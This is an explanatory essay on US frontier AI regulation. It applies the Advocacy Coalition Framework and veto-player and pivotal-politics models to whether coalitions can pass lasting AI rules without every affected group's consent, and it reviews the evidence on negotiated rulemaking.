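# How advocacy coalitions win AI regulation without full stakeholder consensus

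## The dispute over frontier AI rules and who takes part in it

Frontier AI regulation consists of enacted and proposed laws on the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most organised groups in the American debate now favour some oversight of these models, but they disagree about how strict it should be, which harms it should address and whether Congress or the states should write the rules. Campaigners need to know whether a coalition can get lasting rules while important affected groups still object. There is no general agreement yet. In early December 2026, several bills were circulating in Congress, some of them bipartisan. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

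### Basic terms

Frontier AI has no natural boundary, so lawmakers usually define it by the amount of computation used to train a model. A common threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some bills add a test of company size. A 2026 Utah bill used the 10^26 threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). These bills address extreme harms. A June 2026 House draft, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The model had to contribute by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack, or taking harmful action without meaningful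 human oversight.

Stakeholder consensus means that every organised group a rule would affect agrees to it, or at least does not object. This is very hard to achieve because one determined objector can prevent it.

Preemption is the power of federal law to displace state law. In *Federal Preemption*, the Congressional Research Service distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, where Congress's intent to do so is implicit in the law's structure and purpose. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and lets stricter state rules stand. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organisation, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which allows states to set stricter pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. Ceiling preemption bars states from setting stricter rules. Much of the dispute over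 a federal AI law is about whether Congress should choose floor or ceiling preemption.

An advocacy coalition is a set of people and organisations that share basic policy beliefs and coordinate over years to turn them into policy. It wins when it gets its aims into law and keeps them there, or when it blocks a rule it opposes, whether or not its aims are right. Passing a law is not enough, because the law can later be delayed or replaced. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and then postponed it, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built on notices. Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that, in the view of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil-liberties group, the replacement lacked many of the original's safety and testing requirements.

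### The parties and what they want

Groups worried about catastrophic risk want binding duties on frontier developers but differ over how far to go. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for every frontier developer. Irreplaceable, a new group, wants a halt to all frontier development and has opened a seven-figure campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The fear behind that demand has scientific backing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence (AI beyond human level) was comparable to Russian roulette.

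Civil-rights and consumer groups pay more attention to systems already in use, such as those that screen job applicants or watch public places. Their main fear about Congress is that it will pass a weak law that overrides stronger state ones. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued at a Washington panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Unions share the concern about state law and also worry about job losses and employers' use of AI to manage staff.

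A draft bill brought these differences into the open in June 2026. Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed that licensed auditors inspect the largest developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, states would be barred for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. Unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group had a different objection, that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Changing the bill to satisfy one camp would therefore not necessarily have won over the other.

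Child-safety groups focus on chatbots that draw minors into sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. They want age checks, safer design and legal liability for companies. The White House resists their cause less than any other on this side. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it asked Congress to require age assurance and features that reduce both risks, but it opposed "open-ended liability".

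Opponents of AI data centres object to the centres' effect on electricity bills, their water use and their presence in the neighbourhood. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures against data centres in 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). People can oppose data centres without having an opinion about model safety, though some politicians take up both issues. William Lawrence, newly elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

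AI companies have no single position on regulation. According to *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026), in the National Law Review, large established firms often support some regulation, even licences for powerful tools, while startups generally want light rules because compliance costs could bankrupt them before they make a profit. Companies also disagree over whether anyone should publish very powerful models as open source. Among the leading developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both pushed for government guardrails, and Amodei has also called for slower progress.

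Investors want returns and predictable law. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that government should regulate harmful uses of AI but not the development of models. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, sees investors' financial stake as a reason to impose binding rules on AI companies. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would restrain themselves at shareholders' expense.

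Trade associations speak for many firms and tend to take positions their members share, which in this dispute means supporting a single national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is the most visible of them in the preemption fight. Its president, Matt Schruers, told the same panel as Butler that the objective was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake".

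State officials of both parties defend their own authority. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. In June 2026 he and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, had attacked an earlier presidential order against state AI laws.

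The White House wants one light national standard and no new federal regulator. Its framework would forbid states to regulate AI development but let them keep their general laws on children, fraud and consumer protection, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. President Trump has preferred voluntary rules to compulsory ones. In September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed an accord with him that commits each firm to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

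### The case against strict rules

Opponents of strict rules first argue that state laws conflict. President Trump's December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a patchwork of 50 regimes that makes compliance harder, especially for startups. It adds that some states in effect regulate beyond their borders. Schruers gives an example from online safety, where laws require a service to verify users' ages but also restrict the personal information it could use to do so. A small company that cannot meet such demands may leave the state.

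The CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. About $561 billion of the saving is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost wholly on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, a weakness that Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It is also an estimate of the gain from removing state laws, and a strict federal law that displaced them would end the patchwork as well as a lenient one would. The arguments about the patchwork and the savings therefore support a single rulebook more than they support light rules.

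The arguments about innovation and China do concern how strict the rules should be. On this view, the United States is in a race whose winner will gain lasting economic and military advantages, and every month a developer waits for approval helps its Chinese rivals. Trump held back an executive order on testing in May 2026 because he thought parts of the draft could make the country lose its lead. The final version kept testing voluntary, ruled out using it as a basis for licensing and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, also describes AI as an economic and ideological contest with China.

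Some critics also object to the design of particular rules. Cruz opposed a bill for a federal AI safety board because, in his view, it would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He would prefer to give independent judges a role. Schruers says lawmakers should decide what an audit measures, and against which standard, before requiring one. That point is hard to dismiss, since an audit without an agreed standard may certify very little.

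Supporters of regulation answer that the costs are speculative. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), Butler found no evidence that AI companies are unable to comply with existing laws. The China argument is harder to answer with evidence, because its strength depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who accepts Russell's comparison will consider a few months' delay a small loss, while someone who thinks the danger is remote will see a real loss with little in return.

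### How a bill becomes law

A member of the House or Senate introduces a federal bill, which then goes to the committee responsible for its subject. The committee can hold hearings, amend the bill and send it to the full chamber, but most bills get no further than committee. A broad bill may have to go through several committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. A simple majority passes a bill in the House, but in the Senate most bills first need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Senators can skip that step by unanimous consent, the only route that resembles stakeholder consensus, but a single objection blocks it. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried this for the safety-board bill,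 and Cruz objected. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the president's role to favour light-touch legislation, because the current administration wants nothing heavier. Members sometimes avoid this slow process by attaching a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Bills that have not become law when a two-year Congress ends lapse and must be reintroduced.

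### Chronology

- 16 May 2023: Altman tells a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe AI, which Trump revokes in January 2025.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on frontier model safety.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
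- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower frontier safety law.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- 20 March 2026: The White House publishes its legislative framework.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, which carries the safety provisions of their June draft.
- 29 September 2026: Company leaders sign the voluntary accord with Trump, and Cruz blocks Warner's bill.
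- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both chambers of Congress.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan publishes an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand.
- Early December 2026: Irreplaceable opens its campaign for a halt to frontier development.

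## What an advocacy coalition is

A dispute like the one over frontier AI can involve hundreds of organisations over many years, which makes it hard to see who is on whose side. The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the Advocacy Coalition Framework in the 1980s to study such disputes. They group participants by shared beliefs instead of by type of organisation, and they follow a policy for a decade or more. Only one of the framework's routes to policy change requires opponents to agree. *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) catalogued 161 applications of the framework from 2007 to 2014.

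### Subsystems and levels of belief

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith argue that policymaking is so complex that people have to specialise to influence it. The specialists in one policy area and territory, such as Californian water policy, form a policy subsystem. Sabatier (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, includes among them the researchers, journalists and judges who regularly deal with the subject, as well as legislators, officials and lobbyists. A subsystem generally contains two to five advocacy coalitions. Some members of a coalition coordinate closely by drawing up a joint plan, while others only watch what their allies do and act to complement it.

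Sabatier sorts beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature, how to rank values such as liberty and equality, and the proper roles of government and markets. People mostly acquire them in childhood and rarely change them. Policy core beliefs apply such convictions to a whole policy area. They cover how serious its problems are, what causes them, whose welfare counts and how far government should intervene. These two levels are fairly loosely linked, so a conservative who generally prefers markets may still support strict rules on water pollution because they believe markets fail there. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the rules of one programme, its budget or the causes of a problem in one place.

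Most compromise happens at the secondary level. Secondary beliefs are narrow, so changing one takes less evidence and requires fewer people to change their minds. People can also give one up without abandoning their main convictions. Around Lake Tahoe, in California and Nevada, people who want to develop land and people who want to preserve it might agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe. In the AI dispute, how often to audit is a secondary question, while whether the government has the right to halt a dangerous model is closer to the policy core.

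Policy core beliefs are much harder to shift. People accept evidence that fits these beliefs and discount evidence that does not, and they remember defeats better than victories. Sabatier argues that this produces the "devil shift", a tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they probably are. Weible and Nohrstedt, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, cite an exception from Danish pharmacy policy, where a study found that opposing coalitions learned from each other about policy core beliefs as well as details.

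### Routes to policy change

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith at first held that major change, meaning change in the policy core of a government programme, required a shock from outside the subsystem. By 2007 the framework included four routes to major change.

An outside shock is a change in the economy, public opinion, the governing party or another policy area. Sabatier gives the example of the 1979 Iranian revolution, which affected American policy on car pollution through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan. A shock can change policy without opponents agreeing to anything. It changes how much money, public support and access to officials each side has, and a coalition that was in the minority may become dominant.

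A shock can also come from inside the subsystem, when something goes wrong in the policy area itself, as with the Santa Barbara oil spill and petroleum policy. An internal shock can shift resources in the same way as an external one, but it also makes the dominant coalition doubt its own policies, because the failure happened under them. Policy can again change without opponents' consent.

Learning means a lasting change in how people think about a policy as a result of experience or new information. It may take ten years or more, and it mostly affects secondary beliefs. Policy can change without opponents changing their minds, either after the dominant coalition alone has learned something or after evidence has persuaded the policy brokers, who mainly want to limit conflict and find a reasonable solution. Sabatier expects learning between opponents to be easiest where conflict is moderate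 and both sides accept the same data and theory. There is no accepted measure of the chance of an AI catastrophe, so learning looks like a slow route to policy change on the central question about frontier AI.

Negotiated agreement is the one route that requires opponents to agree. It usually starts from a "hurting stalemate", in which every party finds the status quo unacceptable. Weible and Nohrstedt add that the parties must lack another venue for getting what they want. Sabatier recommends bringing in every significant group, including the difficult ones, and giving each a veto. In the United States, a group left out can usually appeal to a court or an agency and undo the agreement. A party content with the status quo has little reason to concede anything, and Sabatier thinks negotiating with such a party is probably a waste of time. An AI developer that prefers no federal law to a strict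 one is in that position.

In the framework, a higher level of government can also impose change without the consent of the losing coalition, as when Congress overrides a state. According to Weible and Nohrstedt, none of these routes is enough by itself, because some coalition still has to exploit the opportunity.

*Policy Change* (2017) covers 148 policy processes from 67 journal articles. Knowt's study notes on that review, also titled *Policy Change*, list how often each route appeared in the 131 processes in which policy changed. The counts add up to more than 131 because 71 of the changes involved several routes.

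| Route | Must opponents agree? | Policy changes in which it appears (of 131) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside shock | No | 78 |
| Learning | No, but someone must change their mind | 73 |
| Negotiated agreement | Yes | 41 |
| Imposed by a higher level of government | No | 20 |
| Shock inside the subsystem | No | 13 |

Researchers identified no negotiated agreement in 90 of the 131 changes, which is good evidence that policy often changes without one. The sample is weaker evidence of how often any route succeeds, because only 17 of the 148 processes ended with policy unchanged. Researchers tend to study laws that passed, and a shock that led to nothing may never become a case study. The sample also leans towards environment and energy, which supplied 54 of the changes. Researchers reported a hurting stalemate in only 12 of the 41 negotiated cases, so either it matters less than Sabatier supposed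 or many researchers did not look for it. They noted that a minority coalition had mobilised in 81 changes, which fits Weible and Nohrstedt's point that someone has to use the opening.

### Coalitions and other kinds of group

Members of an advocacy coalition have more in common, and stay together longer, than members of an alliance of convenience, who back the same measure for different reasons. The state lawmakers' letter against a freeze on state AI laws is close to a pure example of an alliance of convenience. Lawmakers needed only to want the states to keep their power to sign it, and two signatories could disagree completely about how to use that power. Zafonte and Sabatier (2004) suggest in *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process* that earlier research had found both short-lived and long-lived coalitions partly because most scholars had not separated disputes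 over fundamental interests from disputes over secondary ones.

An interest group is a single organisation that presses for its members' or supporters' aims, such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association. It may belong to a coalition, but a coalition usually also includes sympathetic officials, legislators and researchers. A social movement is broader and looser. The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s drew in large numbers of people who were not arms control specialists and had no regular part in making policy. Movements can supply a coalition with what Sabatier calls "mobilizable troops", people who will demonstrate, raise funds and campaign in elections. Such people are especially valuable to coalitions with little money.

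### One AI coalition or two

The three levels of belief are useful for comparing catastrophic-risk advocates with AI-ethics advocates, many of whom work in civil-rights and privacy groups. Neither camp has a single set of beliefs, but each camp's public demands are enough to sort its beliefs roughly into the three levels.

Catastrophic-risk advocates and AI-ethics advocates have fairly similar deep core beliefs. Both think that government should restrain markets to protect people, though catastrophic-risk advocates tend to put the most weight on preventing irreversible loss of life, and AI-ethics advocates on equality and fair treatment. Their policy core beliefs differ more, although both prefer binding law to voluntary promises. Catastrophic-risk advocates think the most serious problem will come from future models, because developers are racing to build systems that they cannot control.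 AI-ethics advocates are most concerned about present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, which they blame on companies and public bodies that use flawed systems on people with little power to object. The two groups' secondary beliefs also differ but do not always conflict. Catastrophic-risk advocates favor computing thresholds and security standards, while AI-ethics advocates favor bias tests and notices to job applicants, and independent audits are useful to both.

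The AI camps count as one coalition or two depending on which policy core beliefs one measures. Sabatier recommends measuring as many as possible, citing a dispute over marine reserves in California. Recreational and commercial fishers both opposed the reserves, which put them in one coalition, but they disagreed about the causes of the problem and worked in separate clusters. The AI camps would likewise form one coalition with a split inside it if support for binding law were the only test, but they look like two once beliefs about the seriousness and causes of the problem are included.

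Consumer advocates and a safety group objected separately to the June draft of the federal frontier bill, which also suggests that they belong to two coalitions. Two coalitions can still agree on details, so joint proposals remain possible. A firmer answer would require asking each organisation whom it works with, as Christopher Weible did for the Californian reserves.

### The EU's 2020 consultation

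The European Union offers some evidence on how beliefs about AI group together. Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, applied the framework to the European Commission's 2020 public consultation on AI, which preceded the EU's AI Act of 2024. Lake kept 326 of the 440 position papers, dropping those that were too short or not in English. A program searched each sentence for keywords, assigned matches to a theme and a level of belief, and gave explicit demands more weight than descriptions. Lake then sorted the papers by similarity into six clusters using k-means clustering, a method in which the number of groups is chosen in advance.

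Papers in the largest cluster focused on technical governance, meaning standards, certification and risk assessment. The other clusters covered fundamental rights, innovation and competitiveness, a mixture of governance concerns, the costs and legal certainty of rules for industry, and medical safety. Beliefs were clearly related to type of organisation, but the clusters did not match it exactly. Companies and business associations wrote about 70% of the papers in the industry cluster, while civil-society groups wrote about 44% of those in the rights cluster and businesses wrote about 15%.

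Lake compared the Commission's 2020 White Paper with the final Act to see which beliefs reached the law. Oversight and enforcement took up a larger share of the Act, while general talk of innovation shrank and remained mainly in specific provisions such as sandboxes, where firms can test products under supervision. Claims about rights lasted where drafters could turn them into bans or duties of human oversight. The technical governance cluster lost the least similarity to the official text, and the industry and innovation clusters lost the most. Lake attributes this pattern to legal drafting, in which a demand survives, whoever makes it, if someone can write it as an enforceable duty.

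This would be a reason for campaigners to arrive with draft obligations instead of principles, but the evidence for it is thin. Lake did not observe the negotiations and acknowledges that the results cannot show why particular beliefs prevailed. A statute will contain more about enforcement than a discussion paper, whoever lobbied for it. The coding makes this problem worse because it counted the word "regulation" towards the governance theme, and the AI Act, like other EU laws of its type, refers to itself as "this Regulation" throughout. The program also coded "competition" in the name of the Catalan Competition Authority as a deep core belief. The share of sentences that express a belief is about 9% in the main text, but an appendix implies about half.

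The six clusters are also not coalitions in Sabatier's sense, because Lake had no evidence of who worked with whom. None of them centres on catastrophic risk, but Lake's list of themes had no category for it, so the study cannot show whether the two camps of AI advocates belong together.

### Objections and replies

Shared belief is hard to distinguish from shared interest. A startup that opposes licensing may sincerely believe that licences harm innovation, but it would also save money without them. Sabatier partly concedes this. Jenkins-Smith and Gilbert St. Clair found, in a study of offshore oil leasing, that self-interest matters more for groups with an economic purpose than for groups with a cause. Daniel Nohrstedt found that participants in Swedish nuclear policy traded some policy core beliefs for party unity and votes. Weible, however, found in the Californian case that shared beliefs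 predicted cooperation better than perceptions of power did. This only partly answers the objection, because power is not the same as interest.

Edella Schlager raised a related objection in *Policy making and collective action* (1995), arguing that researchers had not carefully addressed how people with similar beliefs come to act together when each could leave the work to the others. Sabatier offers three explanations. Allies trust each other, which makes cooperation easy; the devil shift leads them to exaggerate what they would lose if their opponents won; and loose coordination takes little effort. By Sabatier's account, no one had tested these explanations as of 2007.

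The most important objection for AI is that new policy areas lack settled coalitions. *Drivers for policy agreement in nascent subsystems* (Ingold, Fischer and Cairney) studied the politics of fracking in Britain and two Swiss cantons while the rules were still open. It found that participants' agreement on policy design depended far more on whom they had worked with before than on shared ideology. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) lists three signs of a new subsystem: the issue is new or newly framed, government has produced little or no policy on it, and nobody has settled which level of government should handle it. Frontier AI clearly shows the third sign, since Congress and the states are still fighting over who should regulate it. It shows the second less clearly now that California and the EU have laws in force.

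Ingold and colleagues treat a policy area's maturity as a matter of degree, so researchers can keep the framework and expect looser coalitions in newer areas. They note that people entering a new area can bring policy core beliefs from a related, older one. Privacy and civil-rights groups have done this with AI, so their side of the debate may be more settled than the catastrophic-risk side, which had few older policy disputes to draw on.

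## Whose agreement a law needs

An advocacy coalition's success depends on whether anyone with the formal power to block a proposed law does so. Companies, trade associations and campaign groups lack that power, so their objections matter only when they change the decision of someone who has it. A coalition can therefore succeed even if a whole industry opposes the law, or fail after winning over nearly every affected group.

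### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In American federal law, the House, the Senate and the president are all veto players. In a parliamentary coalition, each governing party is one. A British government with its own majority is the only veto player.

Tsebelis argues that change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when the members of each one agree more closely among themselves. Internal agreement matters because a campaigner may find the few votes a bill lacks in a divided party, but has nobody to win over in a party whose members all think alike.

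An extra veto player does not always make a law harder to pass. Suppose an AI law needs the consent of two senators, one who would accept anything up to moderately strict rules and another who would accept only mild ones. Adding a third senator whose limit falls between theirs changes nothing, because the second would already reject everything the third would. A coalition can therefore concentrate on the most reluctant person whose consent it needs.

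Who writes the proposal also matters. According to reading notes on Tsebelis at adambrown.info, a veto player who can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer has a considerable advantage. That player can choose the version it likes best among those the others would accept. The advantage is smaller when the others would accept very little.

### Pivotal politics

Keith Krehbiel, in *Pivotal Politics*, applies similar reasoning to Congress. He argues that the vote that matters most is usually not the one that gives a bill a simple majority. It is the one that ends a filibuster (the use of unlimited debate to block a bill in the Senate) or overrides a veto. Asya Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a course at MIT, sets out the theory as a game with four steps:

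1. The median legislator, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side, proposes a bill or accepts the status quo.
2. The senator whose vote completes the three-fifths majority decides whether to end debate.
3. The president signs the bill or vetoes it.
4. After a veto, the legislator whose vote completes a two-thirds majority decides whether to override it.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that federal AI policy runs on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict rules), and the status quo is 2. The median legislator wants 6, the 60th senator wants 4, the legislator who completes a two-thirds majority wants 3, and the president wants 1. Each prefers the option closer to their own position, and accepts a bill that is exactly as close as the status quo.

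The 60th senator's position is two points stricter than the status quo, so they will accept a law up to two points stricter than their position, for a limit of 6. In general, a person at position *x* will accept a stricter law up to 2*x* − *q*, where *q* is the status quo. If 2*x* − *q* is no higher than *q*, they will accept no tightening.

With a willing president, the median legislator could get the law they want, at 6. But this president is at 1 and prefers the status quo to anything stricter, so the bill has to survive a veto. The override voter, at 3, will accept nothing above 4. The median legislator therefore proposes 4, and Congress passes it over the president's veto.

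Now suppose the status quo is 3.5. The override voter already finds it half a point too strict and will not help to tighten it. The 60th senator would accept a law as strict as 4.5 and the median legislator still wants 6, but nothing stricter than the status quo can pass. Tightening is blocked in the same way at any status quo from 3 up to 6.

| Status quo | Strictest law the 60th senator accepts | Strictest law the override voter accepts | Result |
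|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | Law at 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | Law at 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | Law at 4 |
| 3 | 5 | No tightening | No stricter law |
| 3.5 | 4.5 | No tightening | No stricter law |

In this example, weaker existing rules make a stricter new law possible, because the more the override voter dislikes the status quo, the stricter a law they will accept to replace it. Magazinnik also concludes that extreme policies can change a lot, while moderate ones are hard to move. Once Congress had passed the law at 4, nobody could tighten it until an election or a change of mind shifted a pivotal voter's position. According to the notes on Krehbiel at adambrown.info, new laws tend to land near a pivotal voter's position, well short of the median, unless the status quo was very far away.

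Magazinnik uses family leave as an example of gridlock. In 1990 and 1992, Congress passed bills giving workers unpaid leave, and President George H. W. Bush vetoed both. The Senate voted to override the second veto, but the House fell short of the required two-thirds majority. Bill Clinton signed a similar bill in February 1993, about two weeks after taking office. Business groups still opposed it, but with no veto to override, the bill no longer needed a two-thirds majority.

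### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will also hold 260 of the 435 House seats after a recount in Minnesota, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans have 173, and are the favourites in two Louisiana runoffs on 12 December. The new members take office in January 2027. If every member votes and every Democrat supports a bill, it needs the following help from Republicans:

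| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Some Democrats may not vote for strict AI rules. Jimmy Panetta of California, whose campaign had help from an industry-funded group, has said that federal legislation should preserve American innovation and competitiveness. In the Senate, a bill's supporters need one more Republican vote for each Democrat they lose.

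Some Republicans want federal rules. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill with a Democrat that would make developers submit advanced models for government testing. Lau and colleagues report that Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs a new cross-party AI safety caucus in the House. It therefore looks possible to find four Republican senators, but much harder to find 11 senators and 30 representatives willing to defy a president of their own party.

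This makes Trump the most important veto player until his term ends in January 2029. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won Congress, and then that "at some point we'll probably make deals". A bill he was willing to sign would probably attract four Republican senators without much difficulty. A Senate majority could abolish the 60-vote rule, but that would not help supporters of strict regulation much while he can still veto the result.

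Opponents of strict rules also use the 60-vote requirement to argue for consensus. Jesse Hunt is the spokesman for Leading the Future, an industry-funded group that wants light regulation. In a statement carried by NDTV Profit, he said that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 Senate votes, so its supporters should build a broad coalition. The present rules do require 60 votes, but four Republican senators could supply the missing ones even if most of the companies his group speaks for still objected.

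### Ways to change the count

Legislators may accept a provision they would reject separately if it is part of a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence bill or one of the 12 spending bills that fund the government. In the example above, the override voter at 3 would reject a separate AI law at 5 because it is two points from their position, while the status quo is only one point away. If the law were part of the defence bill, rejecting it would mean rejecting the defence bill too. The override voter would accept the package if they cared more about passing the defence bill than about the AI law being one point further from their position than the status quo.

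A president can be in the same position. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the defence bill, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for online platforms. Congress overrode him with many Republican votes, the only override of his first term. In late 2026 lawmakers of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the next defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported the idea. Their support matters because party and committee leaders largely control what goes into the final text. Opponents of regulation can use the same method, and in 2025 they tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill.

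That budget bill used a procedure called reconciliation, which limits debate and so lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. It is meant for taxes, spending and debt. Any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. Senate supporters tried to satisfy this rule by tying the moratorium to federal broadband money. Democrats could probably use reconciliation to fund government testing of AI models or to tax large computing clusters, but probably not to require audits or licences. The president could still veto such a bill.

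Legislators also trade their support. A senator may back an AI bill in return for money for their state, a vote on another bill, or a concession elsewhere in the same bill. The June draft included a trade of the last kind, audits in exchange for a freeze on state laws, which turned unions and consumer groups against the draft.

### Where the model fails

Krehbiel's model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Magazinnik lists four of its assumptions that might not hold: parties have no influence, members can freely amend bills, everyone's views fit on a single scale, and interest groups and local spending projects play no part.

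Party leaders and committee chairs, not the median legislator, usually decide which bills reach a vote. Some incoming House committee leaders have already lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' authority over the subject. A chair who refuses to take up a bill can usually stop it even if most members would vote for it. Party loyalty can have a similar effect in the Senate, where a Republican who likes an AI bill may vote against it to avoid a quarrel with Trump.

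A single scale of strictness also leaves out the dispute over state law. A senator might want demanding federal rules but prefer no federal law to one with ceiling preemption. Changing the preemption clause could gain some votes and lose others, so the senator who casts the 60th vote might change with each draft. Representative Lori Trahan has this problem with the FRONTIER Act, which she may advance without her Republican co-author. House Democrats can pass it alone, but it would still need Republican votes in the Senate.

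The model also treats people's positions as fixed and known. Many legislators have probably not made up their minds about frontier AI, so campaigners may be able to persuade a pivotal voter as well as bargain for their vote. The model is therefore more useful for identifying whom to persuade than for predicting what will pass.

### The case for consensus

There are still good reasons to seek agreement from everyone a rule affects. People who helped write a rule may see it as more legitimate and comply with it more willingly. They also have less reason to challenge it in court, where a company could delay an audit requirement for years.

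American agencies have tested these claims through negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency sets up a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff to draft a regulation. If the committee reaches consensus, the agency normally publishes the draft as its proposed rule and takes public comments as usual. Philip Harter, a lawyer, did more than anyone to develop the idea. According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2024), his design called for a neutral mediator to run the talks, and any result needed every participant's consent unless they had agreed otherwise. The agency could also explain what it would probably do if the talks failed, so that everyone knew the alternative to an agreement.

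Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked whether negotiated rulemaking achieved its two main purposes, saving time and preventing lawsuits. He found that agencies completed only 35 negotiated rules from 1983 to 1996, fewer than one in a thousand of their final rules, and abandoned another 13 attempts before reaching consensus. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed 12 of the 35, more than any other agency.

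The EPA's negotiated rules took an average of 2.8 years, compared with 3.0 years for a group of its more substantial rules. The difference disappeared when Coglianese added three unfinished negotiations. The talks also took much more of participants' time. A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, spent 30 full days negotiating a rule on wood stoves and thought ordinary written comments would have taken three.

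Opponents challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with 26% of all EPA rules issued from 1987 to 1991 and 35% of significant rules under two major environmental laws from 1980 to 1991. Coglianese found no analysis behind the claim, often made by supporters of negotiation, that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court.

Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation increases lawsuits. If each rule had a 35% chance of being challenged in court, six or more would be challenged about one time in five. The sample is evidence against the claim that negotiation greatly reduces lawsuits. If negotiation had halved that risk, the chance of six or more challenges would be about 1%.

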